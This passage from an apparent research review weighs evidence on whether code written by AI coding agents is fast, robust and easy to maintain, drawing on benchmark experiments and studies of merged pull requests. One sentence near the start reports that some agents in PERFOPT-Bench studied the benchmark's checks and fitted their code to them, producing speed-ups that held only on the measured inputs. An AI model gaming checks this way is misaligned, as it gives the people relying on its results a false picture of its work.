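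|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf did worst because it times the projects' ordinary tests, and most of the experts' improvements barely changed how long those tests took. Of the 450 tasks in GSO and SWE-fficiency that met their standard every time, at least one of ten agents matched or beat the expert on 384. A single agent would do worse than the best of ten, but this shows that current agents can match most of the experts' speed-ups.

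An agent can also produce a speed-up that works only on the inputs used to measure it. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that some of the largest speed-ups came from agents that had studied how the benchmark checked their programs and fitted the code to those checks. They recommend measuring again with different but equivalent data. A scale test that the agent can see needs the same precaution.

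Speed-ups that agents submit to real projects are just as uneven. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged speed-ups and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Only 11% of the 1,262 agent-written speed-ups they studied came with a performance test or benchmark. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, that the pull requests they studied rarely quantified trade-offs, such as the extra memory a cache uses.

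People also write changes that slow programs down. Chen and Shang, cited by Qi and colleagues, found that 19.6% of the commits they studied in Hadoop and 67.4% of those in RxJava made at least one operation significantly slower. Both are established Java projects, and the commits date from before coding agents.

### When the environment changes

A change in a program's environment can also make it fail on inputs it has always handled. Testers can often look for these faults by rerunning the existing tests under different conditions.

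| Change | How to simulate it |
|---|---|
| Another version of a language or library | Run the tests on the oldest and newest supported versions, and on previews of the next one |
| Another date or time zone | Replace the program's clock, and set the machine to several time zones |
| Several users at once | Run operations in parallel, with pauses added at risky points |
| A different machine | Limit memory and processors, change folder names, and use another type of processor |

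Version C relies on dictionaries keeping insertion order, which Python has guaranteed only since version 3.7. On Python 3.5, `unique([3, 3, 1])` returns `[1, 3]`. The one existing test would catch this only if someone ran it on the older version.

The Astropy patches show that the same code can deserve different verdicts depending on when it was written. The developers' 2018 repair used a comparison tool called `LooseVersion`, from a module that Python 3.12 later removed. They couldn't have known this would happen, so the failure doesn't count against them. An agent that writes the same code for a current project could know about the removal, so the failure can count against the agent.

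Date faults usually appear only at particular times. Suppose a program finds "tomorrow" by adding 24 hours. At 23:30 on the Saturday before British clocks go forward, it gets 00:30 on Monday and skips Sunday. A test that uses the real clock would miss this fault on almost every day of the year, so the tester has to set the clock to that hour. Leap days and the end of the year are also worth testing.

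Concurrency faults, which occur when operations overlap, are harder to trigger. Suppose two requests each read a counter at 7, add one and write back 8. The counter should be 9. If the overlap occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it. Adding a short pause between the read and the write makes the overlap much more likely.

Some failures arise because the agent never checked whether its code would work where the program runs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes one case, in which a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extend a program on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs code in a restricted environment. The agent added a storage library that needed a component the service lacked, and the live system crashed until the developer restored an earlier version. Running the program once in a copy of the real environment would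 probably have exposed the fault. The case is one of 547 safety failures that the paper confirmed from user reports. Such reports can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

Tran and colleagues' study at Google gives a rough measure of frequency. They divided the number of automatic-checker warnings per line of AI-written C++ by the number per line of human-written C++.

| Type of warning | AI rate divided by human rate |
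|---|---|
| Outdated or deprecated functions | 1.41 |
| Risky number conversions | 1.25 |
| Concurrency | 1.01 |
| Portability to other systems | 1.01 |
| Mismatch with the operating environment | 0.33 |

The first row is the most relevant to future upgrades, because later versions are likely to remove deprecated functions. But these results are weak evidence about environmental failures. They come from one company and one language, and checkers that read code without running it miss many concurrency and date faults. Warnings about the operating environment were so rare that the low ratio in the last row means little.

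Human-written code can also fail because of its environment. When Chen and colleagues reran the optimisation benchmarks, 6 of the 740 tasks failed to produce usable results, for reasons that included missing data, missing libraries and an instruction that one type of processor didn't support.

A more direct measurement would be to run agents' passing patches and the reference patches for the same tasks under newer libraries, other time zones and parallel use, and compare how many of each fail. The tester would also need to run the unpatched code under each change. If an upgrade breaks the unpatched project, that failure shouldn't count against either patch.

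## Making the next change on top of an agent's patch

Patched code may run on longer inputs and with newer libraries, and sooner or later someone also edits it. Suppose the next task for `unique` is to add an option that ignores capitalization, so that `["Ann", "Bob", "ann"]` gives `["Ann", "Bob"]`. In Version B, a programmer only has to compare lower-case copies of the names. After the same edit to Version A, the code still compares each name only with the last one kept, so it returns all three names and fails the test, even though the programmer did what the task asked.

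### The same task from two starting points

A failed later task doesn't prove that the earlier patch was at fault, because the task may simply be hard. Researchers therefore run the later task twice, once on the developers' earlier code and once on an agent's. The task description, the agent doing the work, its limits and the tests all stay the same. For *N* tasks, the difference in success rate is

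Δ = (tasks solved only from the agent's code − tasks solved only from the developers' code) / *N*

Tasks that the agent solves from both starting points, or from neither, cancel out. If 100 tasks include 12 that it solves only from the developers' code and 7 that it solves only from the agent's code, Δ is −5 percentage points. Agents' results vary from run to run, so even if the two starting points are equally good, some tasks will fall into each group by chance, but the groups should be about the same size.

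### Rebuilding functions from a skeleton

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, make this comparison with a framework called CodeThread, which adds an earlier step to an ordinary benchmark task:

1. CodeThread deletes the bodies of the functions that the task concerns and leaves their names and parameters. The result is a skeleton.
2. A language model reads the original functions and describes what each one should do.
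3. An agent fills in the skeleton from the description.
4. A filter keeps the agent's version only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and fails all the fail-to-pass tests. Passing the first set shows that the old behaviour is back. Failing the second shows that the agent hasn't already solved the benchmark task.
5. The agent attempts the original benchmark task on the developers' functions (human-then-agent) and on its own (agent-then-agent).

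Four models went through these steps on four benchmarks. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model built on its own functions instead of the developers'. It covers only tasks that passed the filter for all four models.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
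| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (adding features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The largest drop is 13.1 points, and in four of the 16 comparisons the agent did at least as well on its own functions. Several of these figures come from very few tasks. The models had only 16 FeatBench tasks in common, so Claude's gain there is one task and GPT-5's loss is two. Judging by the percentages, they shared 32 tasks on SWE-bench Multilingual, so every difference in that row is a single task.

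The combined result, from more than 2,500 pairs that include tasks not every model shared, is more reliable. Success fell from about 53% on the developers' code to about 48% on the agent's patch. The two starting points gave different outcomes in 454 cases. The developers' code did better in 292 of these (64.3%) and the agent's patch in 162, whereas chance alone would give about 227 each. The average drop was 8.2 points for refactoring tasks, which reorganise code, and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

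Patel and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the 292 cases from the 162. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of an outcome. Standard measures of the agent's functions, such as length and number of branches, did not predict which group a case fell into. Changes to the functions' input checks or error handling multiplied the odds in favour of the developers' code by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise a 50% chance of a win for the developers' code to 65%.

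Suppose an agent restores `unique` and adds a line that returns an empty list whenever there is nothing to process. If the input is `None` instead of a list, Versions A, B and C stop with an error, but the agent's version returns `[]`. No existing test covers this case, so the agent's version passes, but a later task may depend on the error. In a real case, a function in a cluster-management program returned zero when it failed to move some data, which signalled the rest of the program to stop. The agent's version printed certain errors and carried on. The next patch kept that behaviour, and a test for the later task failed because of it.

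Such differences explain only part of the gap. The regression accounts for little of the variation (its pseudo-*R*², a rough measure of fit, is 0.069). A language model examined 262 cases in which the agent's functions behaved differently from the developers' and the later task failed only on the agent's version. It traced 54 of the failures (20.6%) to that difference in behavior. The causes of most of the others are unknown.

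### Three tasks in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* describes SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode has three tasks from one project's history, in their original order. The researchers replayed the developers' patches and kept an episode only if each task's tests still passed after the later patches, apart from a few tests that a later patch deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code must be responsible.

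Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, attempted the episodes with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran the second and third tasks of each episode once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of their own, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs. Each task began in a fresh session, so only the code carried over.

Agents' solve rate on new tasks was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code. This gap grew from 4.0 points on an episode's second task to 7.2 on the third. When the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass, the overall gap was 14.0 points.

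The researchers then divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code had an inherited test failure, meaning a test for an earlier task was failing before the new task began.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Change in points | Change for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
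| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task still needs doing | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

In the last row, agents succeeded only when starting from their own code 53 times and only when starting from the developers' code 36 times. That is a difference of 17 out of 619, or 2.7 percentage points, in favor of their own code. The 95% interval is −0.5 to +6.1, so any disadvantage of starting from their own code is probably half a point at most on this measure. For the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so the disadvantage could be nearly four points.

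About nine-tenths of the loss on new tasks came from code that already failed an earlier test. Most of these inherited failures are not latent defects in the strict sense, because the tests that exposed them existed when the agent submitted its patch, although the agent couldn't see them. SWE-bench would have marked the patch as a failure immediately, but in this experiment the agent had to build on it. Agents often continued from failed patches, since they solved only about 43% of the first tasks in these runs.

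In 28% of the failures, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started from code that lacked a feature. Another 38% gave wrong results. In 26%, a name was missing or a function took different parameters, which may only mean that the agent and the developers made different choices. Agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks when the inherited failures were all wrong results, so the loss does not depend on such mismatches.

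Agents sometimes copied their own mistakes. In a library that reads lists of code changes, Claude Code had to write a function that accepts the text as a string. Its function split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code and used their method, but when it started from its own code, it reused the faulty split and failed again.

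A team can prevent much of this by adding each task's tests to the project's suite and running the whole suite after every change. Failures then appear while the agent is still working on the patch that caused them.

### CronTab: a true latent defect

The CronTab patch, by contrast, passed the tests for two tasks before it caused a failure. Its job was to move the module from Python 2 to Python 3, which dropped a counting function called `xrange` in favour of `range`. The developers handled this once for the whole module:

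```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range
```

The agent instead replaced the old names only inside `next`, the one function that the task exercised. Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange` in other places. This code ran on top of the developers' patch, but on top of the agent's patch it stopped with an error because the name didn't exist. That is why the agent later failed the weekday task, although the broken code had nothing to do with weekdays.

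This meets the definition of a latent defect because the patch passed the checks at the time, developers on a Python 2 project could be expected to keep using `xrange`, and a fix of about the same complexity would have survived. The later code also used `_number_types`, a name the developers had invented, and an error from that name alone shouldn't count against the agent. But the missing `xrange` was enough to break the module.

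Defects like this seem uncommon in SWE-Maintain. Agents solved 36 of the 619 tasks only when they started from the developers' code, and that count includes chance failures as well as any caused by such defects.

### Why the two experiments disagree

CodeThread used only agent-written code that passed the existing tests, and success still fell by about five points. In SWE-Maintain, the drop disappeared under what looks like the same condition.

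The conditions differ in how thoroughly they test the code. Every SWE-Maintain task has tests that fail before the change and pass after it, so code with no inherited failures has passed tests of what the agent had to write. CodeThread's pass-to-pass tests come from the original benchmark and may barely test some behaviour of the deleted functions. In the bug-fixing tasks, they must have missed at least the bug to be fixed, because the developers' functions contained it and still passed. The link with input checks and error handling fits this explanation, since ordinary tests often don't cover either.

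CodeThread also has the agent rewrite whole functions, and the next task concerns those same functions. In SWE-Maintain, by contrast, the developers' median patch changed 17 lines, and 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones. If agent-written code is slightly harder to build on, CodeThread is therefore more likely to show it. But rewriting a working function from a description is unusual. The developers' version may contain years of small corrections that the description leaves out, in which case the agent had less information than the developers did.

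CodeThread's filter may also make agents look worse. Suppose the developers' function is Version A and the benchmark task is to fix its result for `[3, 1, 3]`. An agent that restores the function as Version B has fixed the bug before anyone reports it, so the filter drops the task, but it keeps the task if the agent repeats the developers' mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and argue that the filter keeps a large majority of tasks, but their full results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified cover only 215 of the 441 tasks they started with.

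Noise explains little of the overall drop in CodeThread, because noise alone would not favour the developers' code in 292 of 454 cases. Noise matters more for SWE-Maintain's gain of 2.7 points. Both experiments ran each task once per starting point. On the first task of each SWE-Maintain episode, the two runs start from identical code, yet the runs labelled as agent history still did 1.8 points better. The 2.7-point gain is therefore hardly larger than the difference between two identical conditions.

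Models may also do worse on an agent's rewrite because they remember the developers' code from training, and a remembered fix may not fit the rewritten function. De Koning and colleagues found that the repair rates of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on well-known Java bugs fell by 4 to 5 points after harmless rewriting, which is close to CodeThread's average drop. If memory were the main cause, though, the drop should be largest on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks have been public longest. The combined results show a drop of about 3 points there and about 6 on the newer SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Maintain adds that memory should also have helped agents working on the developers' code in its experiment, yet agents did no worse on their own code once it passed the earlier tests.

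CodeThread also used older models, from 2025 and early 2026. The newer models in SWE-Maintain may write code that is easier to extend. Neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026.

Test strength and the amount of rewritten code are probably the most important differences. Together they suggest that agent-written code is a good starting point when tests have checked the new behaviour closely, and a slightly worse one when only older tests have. But SWE-Maintain's favourable result comes from easier tasks, and nobody has shown that it holds for harder ones. Agents starting from the developers' code passed every test in 54.3% of the pairs where their own code was also sound, compared with 23.7% of the others.

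Researchers could separate these explanations by using a tool such as PatchDiff to compare the agent-written functions in CodeThread with the developers' versions, and keeping only those that behave the same. If the drop remained, its cause would have to be something other than behaviour that the tests missed.

### Checking the structure directly

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, check an agent's code for design shortcuts directly, without waiting for a later task to fail. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, called probes, in which an agent can either follow the existing design or take a shortcut that works equally well today. A solution has to satisfy both hidden tests, which check its behaviour, and a separate program called the structural oracle, which inspects the code for signs of the shortcut.

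In one probe, a program already reads and validates search filters, and the agent has to make it accept a new one-line format such as `status=open, priority=3`. The intended solution converts the line into the program's existing form and passes it to the existing validator, while the shortcut is to write a second validator. Both approaches work, but if someone later changes what counts as a valid priority and edits only one validator, the program will treat the same filter differently depending on its format. The oracle looks for the shortcut by searching for number-reading functions and repeated error messages outside the validation files.

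Zhu and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and a way of running it. The combinations solved 36.2% of the probes on average, and the best solved 57.1%. The average success rate was 53.5% on probes with a single change but 20.6% on those with several changes in a row. The hardest category was dependency control, which means keeping modules from relying on parts of the program they don't need. Only 2 of 46 attempts in this category succeeded (4.3%), though it has just two probes.

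Most of the failures were code that didn't compile or failed the ordinary tests, and had nothing to do with hidden structure. Agents could read files but not run anything, which must have hurt their results. Of the 483 attempts, 239 passed the behaviour tests. The more relevant failures are the 64 of those (27%) that failed the structural check.

Some of those 64 are debatable. One probe requires an `add` function that works for whole numbers, then for two kinds of decimal number, then for very large whole numbers. Seventeen of the 23 combinations wrote a separate one-line definition for each type. The oracle rejects this and accepts a single generic definition, which would need no new code for the next type. But the separate definitions give the right answers, and adding a fifth takes a few seconds. They are mild technical debt, or possibly none under the yagni ("you aren't gonna need it")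 argument.

Five of the probes, including the one about filters, went unsolved by every combination. These probes may be hard, or their oracles may accept too narrow a range of designs. Zhu and colleagues tested the oracles on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which makes crude errors less likely. Those tests can't show whether the oracles would accept a good design that their writers hadn't thought of.

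### Longer sequences

Two or three tasks may be too few for small problems to build up. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) grouped 304 bugs into 100 chains in which the developers' fixes touch the same files, functions or classes. They ran seven models on each bug, starting both from code with the developers' earlier fixes and from code with the model's own. Success fell from 58.9% with the developers' fixes to 36.5% with the models' own. The first bug in each chain starts from the same code either way, so the average loss on the other 204 bugs must be about 33 percentage points.

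Jin and colleagues describe how an earlier patch can make a later one fail by changing too much or too little. In one case, an agent rewrote three unrelated files, and a later fix to two of them failed all eight of its tests. In another, the developers changed five files but the agent changed only the two that the issue named, and a later test failed because it needed the changes to the other three. Whether the second case should count against the agent depends on whether the issue and the code gave any sign that those three files mattered.

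The loss is much larger than in SWE-Maintain, probably in part because every chain consists of overlapping fixes. But failed patches also stay in place in this comparison, and there are no separate results for chains where the earlier fixes had passed, so much of the loss may come from inherited test failures.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) have agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, agents build a tool that searches Python files for text, then extend it to handle other languages, search by code structure and make corrections automatically. Agents see only a description of the required behaviour at each stage. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% excluding tests from earlier stages. No agent got through a whole problem without a failure.

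Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of a program's complexity sits in a few large functions. They gave each function a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

The erosion score is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined mass of 200, so a program containing all eleven has an erosion of 0.5. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 repositories that people maintain. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the repositories. The comparison is harsh on the agents because their programs were young and gained a major feature at every stage, while the repositories were established projects. These figures therefore don't show how people would have done on the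 same problems.

Another experiment casts doubt on whether erosion causes the failures. When GPT 5.5 was instructed to avoid bloated code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Like the regression in CodeThread, this suggests that tidier code doesn't reliably help the next agent succeed.

*SWE-CI* covers longer stretches of real history. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, took 100 pairs of versions of Python projects, with an average of 233 days and 71 commits between the earlier version and the later one. One agent compares the current code with the tests of the later version and writes up to five requirements. A second agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The score is a weighted average:

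*e* = (γ*a*₁ + γ²*a*₂ + … + γᴺ*a*ₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

*N* is the number of rounds and *a* is the progress made by the end of each one, where 1 means that as many tests pass as in the later version. If γ is above 1, later rounds count for more. An agent with progress of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 over three rounds scores 0.6 when γ is 1 and about 0.77 when γ is 2. This is meant to reward code that stays easy to change. But no run starts a later round from the developers' code, so a high score could come from code that is easy to extend or from an agent that is good at extending any code.

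Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression, meaning a failure in a test that had passed before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, managed this on more than half. The risk from any single change can still be small. An agent with a 7% chance of causing a regression in each round would complete 20 rounds without one only 23% of the time.

### Can an agent stand in for a human maintainer?

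All of these experiments use an agent to make the later change. The CodeThread researchers considered having people build on the agents' code but decided it would take too many developers. Yet people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-generated files, according to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026).

Code that is hard for people to understand also seems to be harder for some models to change safely. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had models tidy up 5,000 short Python programs without changing the programs' behavior. Medium-sized models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs that scored well on CodeHealth, a measure of how easy code is for people to understand. Some of the researchers work for CodeScene, the company that sells the measure.

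A stronger agent may succeed about as often on messy code as on clean code, but with more work. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made a clean and a messy version of each of six projects, with the same behavior in both, then ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, ten times per version. It passed about as many tests on either version, but on the clean code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding messy code, but their main result, the similar pass rate, does not favor its products.

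The best evidence about human developers comes from a randomised trial, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Developers first added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. Another 75 developers were then randomly assigned the resulting code and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI help and 173 minutes for code written without it. The interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. It also provides little evidence about patches that an agent writes alone, because it dates from late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that completed lines or answered questions, and the developers remained responsible for the code.

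People and agents may differ most in how they treat inherited test failures. In SWE-Maintain, agents almost never repaired them, but each agent started with no memory of the earlier task and no access to its tests. A maintainer who had read the bug reports would know what was broken and might fix it first. A person, though, may misunderstand a 240-line function that an agent can read in seconds. A small trial could measure both effects by giving developers a few dozen of CodeThread's later tasks, half of them starting from the agents' functions.

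## What happens to agent code after it is merged

In controlled follow-on tasks, researchers choose the next change. Open-source maintainers have been merging agents' pull requests since late 2024, and some of that code has since been changed. Researchers can search the projects' histories to see what happened to it.

Most of these studies start from AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) had opened by August 2025, but only 6,618 that people opened. Although the studies share much of their data, they disagree about whether agent code fares better or worse than human code, partly because they measure different things.

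### Three ways to follow merged code

Suppose an agent's Version B of `unique` is merged into a project on 1 March. The lists get longer, and on 1 September a developer replaces Version B with Version C because a nightly job no longer finishes.

A study of follow-up fixes checks whether a later pull request repairs a defect in an earlier one within a fixed period. If the period is 30 days, Version B counts as a success because its repair came after 184 days.

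A survival study measures how long lines last before someone changes or deletes them. Version B's lines last 184 days. Many other lines are still untouched when the study ends, and the statistics treat them as having lasted at least that long. The result is usually a hazard ratio, which compares how fast the remaining lines change:

rate of change for agent lines = hazard ratio × rate of change for human lines

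A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that if 10 in every 10,000 remaining human lines change on a given day, 8 in every 10,000 remaining agent lines change that day. Agent lines last longer than human lines when the ratio is below 1 and change sooner when it is above 1.

The SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, works backwards from a repair:

1. Find commits whose messages contain words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash".
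2. List the lines that each of these commits changed or deleted.
3. Search the project's history for the commit that last edited each of those lines.
4. Label that earlier commit as bug-inducing.

SZZ would trace the September repair back to the agent only if the developer called it a fix. A message such as "make unique faster" contains none of the words usually used to identify fixes. If someone had renamed `kept` to `result` in May, SZZ would attribute most of the function to that renaming. SZZ also can't trace a repair that only adds lines, because it works from the lines a repair changes or deletes.

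Until somebody notices the slowdown in September, Version B looks sound on all three measures.

### Evidence that agent code needs more repair

The most direct evidence against agents comes from follow-up fixes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied merged pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. For each one, they searched for pull requests that were merged into the same project within the next 30 days, were labeled "fix" in AIDev, and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files edited in nearly every change, such as changelogs.

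A later change to the same file may not repair the earlier one, so two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later change fixed the specific change made in the earlier one. They agreed on 45. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the other 4,716 pairs. In a check of 100 of its classifications, 54 of the 60 pairs it had classified as fixes were fixes, and this accuracy was the same for agents' merges as for people's.

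| Merged pull requests | Number | Followed by a possible fix | Followed by a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents | 2,012 | 20.9% | 3.68% |
| By people | 4,063 | 14.7% | 2.34% |

Agents had about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

However, AIDev may be missing many fixes to human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers all 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 Python projects over roughly the same period, of which the five agents opened 9,428. AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests, from 818 projects, must therefore be a small sample of what people submitted. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes among the pull requests in AIDev and found that agents made 69.6% of the fixes to their own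 merges, while people made 89.1% of the fixes to theirs, so if the missing pull requests are mostly human, the missing fixes are mostly to human code.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 5% of all merges need a fix, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Agents make 70% of the fixes to agent code and 10% of the fixes to human code, and people make the rest. The dataset includes every agent pull request but only a third of the human ones.

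observed rate for agent code = 5% × (0.7 + 0.3/3) = 4%

observed rate for human code = 5% × (0.1 + 0.9/3) = 2%

Agent code would seem to need twice as many fixes even if the true rates were equal. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same matching rules to both groups, but that doesn't correct for missing pull requests. The real size of this bias is unknown, so the ratio of 1.62 is weaker evidence than it appears from its interval.

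*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises two other studies whose results also favour human code. Xia and Miller followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent lines changed or disappeared at about the same rate as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, not statistically significant), but changes that fixed defects were more common in agent code (hazard ratio 1.49). Popescu and colleagues checked commits after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human commits were slightly more likely to still have all their lines.

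### Evidence that it does not

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked the lines of code from 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months, until the end of 2025. They compared agent lines only with human lines in the same project, because some projects rewrite their code much faster than others.

The researchers gave every pull request the same total weight, because a few enormous ones contain a large share of the lines and would dominate a simple count. By the end of the study, someone had modified 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given time an agent line was about 17% less likely to change than a human line. When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference.

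The reasons for the changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. This small difference is in the same direction as the one Xia and Miller found.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched 180 million repositories for traces of agents, such as signatures in commit messages. They compared how often commits by three agents were reverted, or completely undone, with how often human commits in the same projects were.

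| Agent | Agent commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Two of the three did better than people and one did worse.

Khosravani and Mockus also used a simplified version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they found the previous commit to the same file and checked whether an agent had made it. They then divided the agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. For example, if an agent made 30% of all commits but only 10% of the previous commits, the ratio would be 0.33. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

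Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence because 15% to 46% of the later commits were missing from their data, often including the true previous commit. The ratios count only fixes by people, although agents may make many of the fixes to their own code. They would also be low if agents and people worked on different files, because a human fix would then usually follow a human commit.

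Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used the standard version of SZZ on 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and drew equal numbers from both groups in each quarter. In all four quarters, a smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter (*p* = 0.021), and it would not be significant after correcting for four tests. If there were no real difference, the same group would still have the smaller share in all four quarters about one time in eight.

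The tool they used also makes many mistakes. In an earlier evaluation by Rosa and colleagues, it found 67% of the known bug-inducing commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug. Errors like these can hide a large difference. Suppose 10% of human pull requests and 5% of agent ones introduce a bug. If the tool had that accuracy on the human pull requests, it would flag about 17% of them. With the same error rates, it would flag about 14% of the agent ones, so the twofold difference would appear as a ratio of 1.2. The study therefore gives no sign that agents introduce more bugs, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

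### Eighty-eight analyses of the same lines

Rahman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different methods. In their re-analysis, they took the same 215 projects and varied how they tracked lines, which files they kept, what they counted and how they calculated uncertainty. They ran 88 combinations of these choices, which they call specifications.

How researchers track a line of code greatly affects how accurately they detect changes to it. Some identify a line by its number in the file, so adding a line at the top can make every line below it seem to change. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand and estimated that only 36% of the modifications this method reported were real. A method that follows a line when it moves was right 99% of the time.

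The results also depended on whether the researchers included files generated by tools. Many projects store such files, and regenerating one can change thousands of lines that nobody wrote by hand. Nearly all the generated lines in this data came from human pull requests, and most were from a single file. When the researchers compared lines across all projects, the hazard ratio for Devin was 0.90 without these files and 0.39 with them, which would make its code seem far more durable than people's.

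Even that figure depended on one pull request, which added 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines. Few of them ever changed.

| How the comparison counts Devin's code | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 |
| Every line counts once, without the largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Every block of adjacent lines counts once | 1.56 |

The other difficulty is estimating uncertainty. One commit can modify hundreds of lines, so 644,177 lines contain far less information than 644,177 independent observations would. For Devin, treating lines as independent makes the interval about 50 times too narrow. Clustering the errors by project corrects this by allowing for lines in the same project changing together.

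Each row of the next table counts the verdicts from 22 specifications. Developers usually direct the work of the supervised agents (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code), but they hand Devin whole tasks.

| Agents | Compared with human code | Verdicts if lines are independent: longer / no difference / sooner | Verdicts with errors clustered by project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | In all projects | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
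| Supervised | In the same project | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin | In all projects | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin | In the same project | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

When researchers run many analyses, some results will be significant by chance. To estimate how many, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. Fewer than 1 in 100 shuffles produced as many "longer" verdicts as the real data did for the supervised agents. Shuffling often produced at least as many "sooner" verdicts as the three for Devin.

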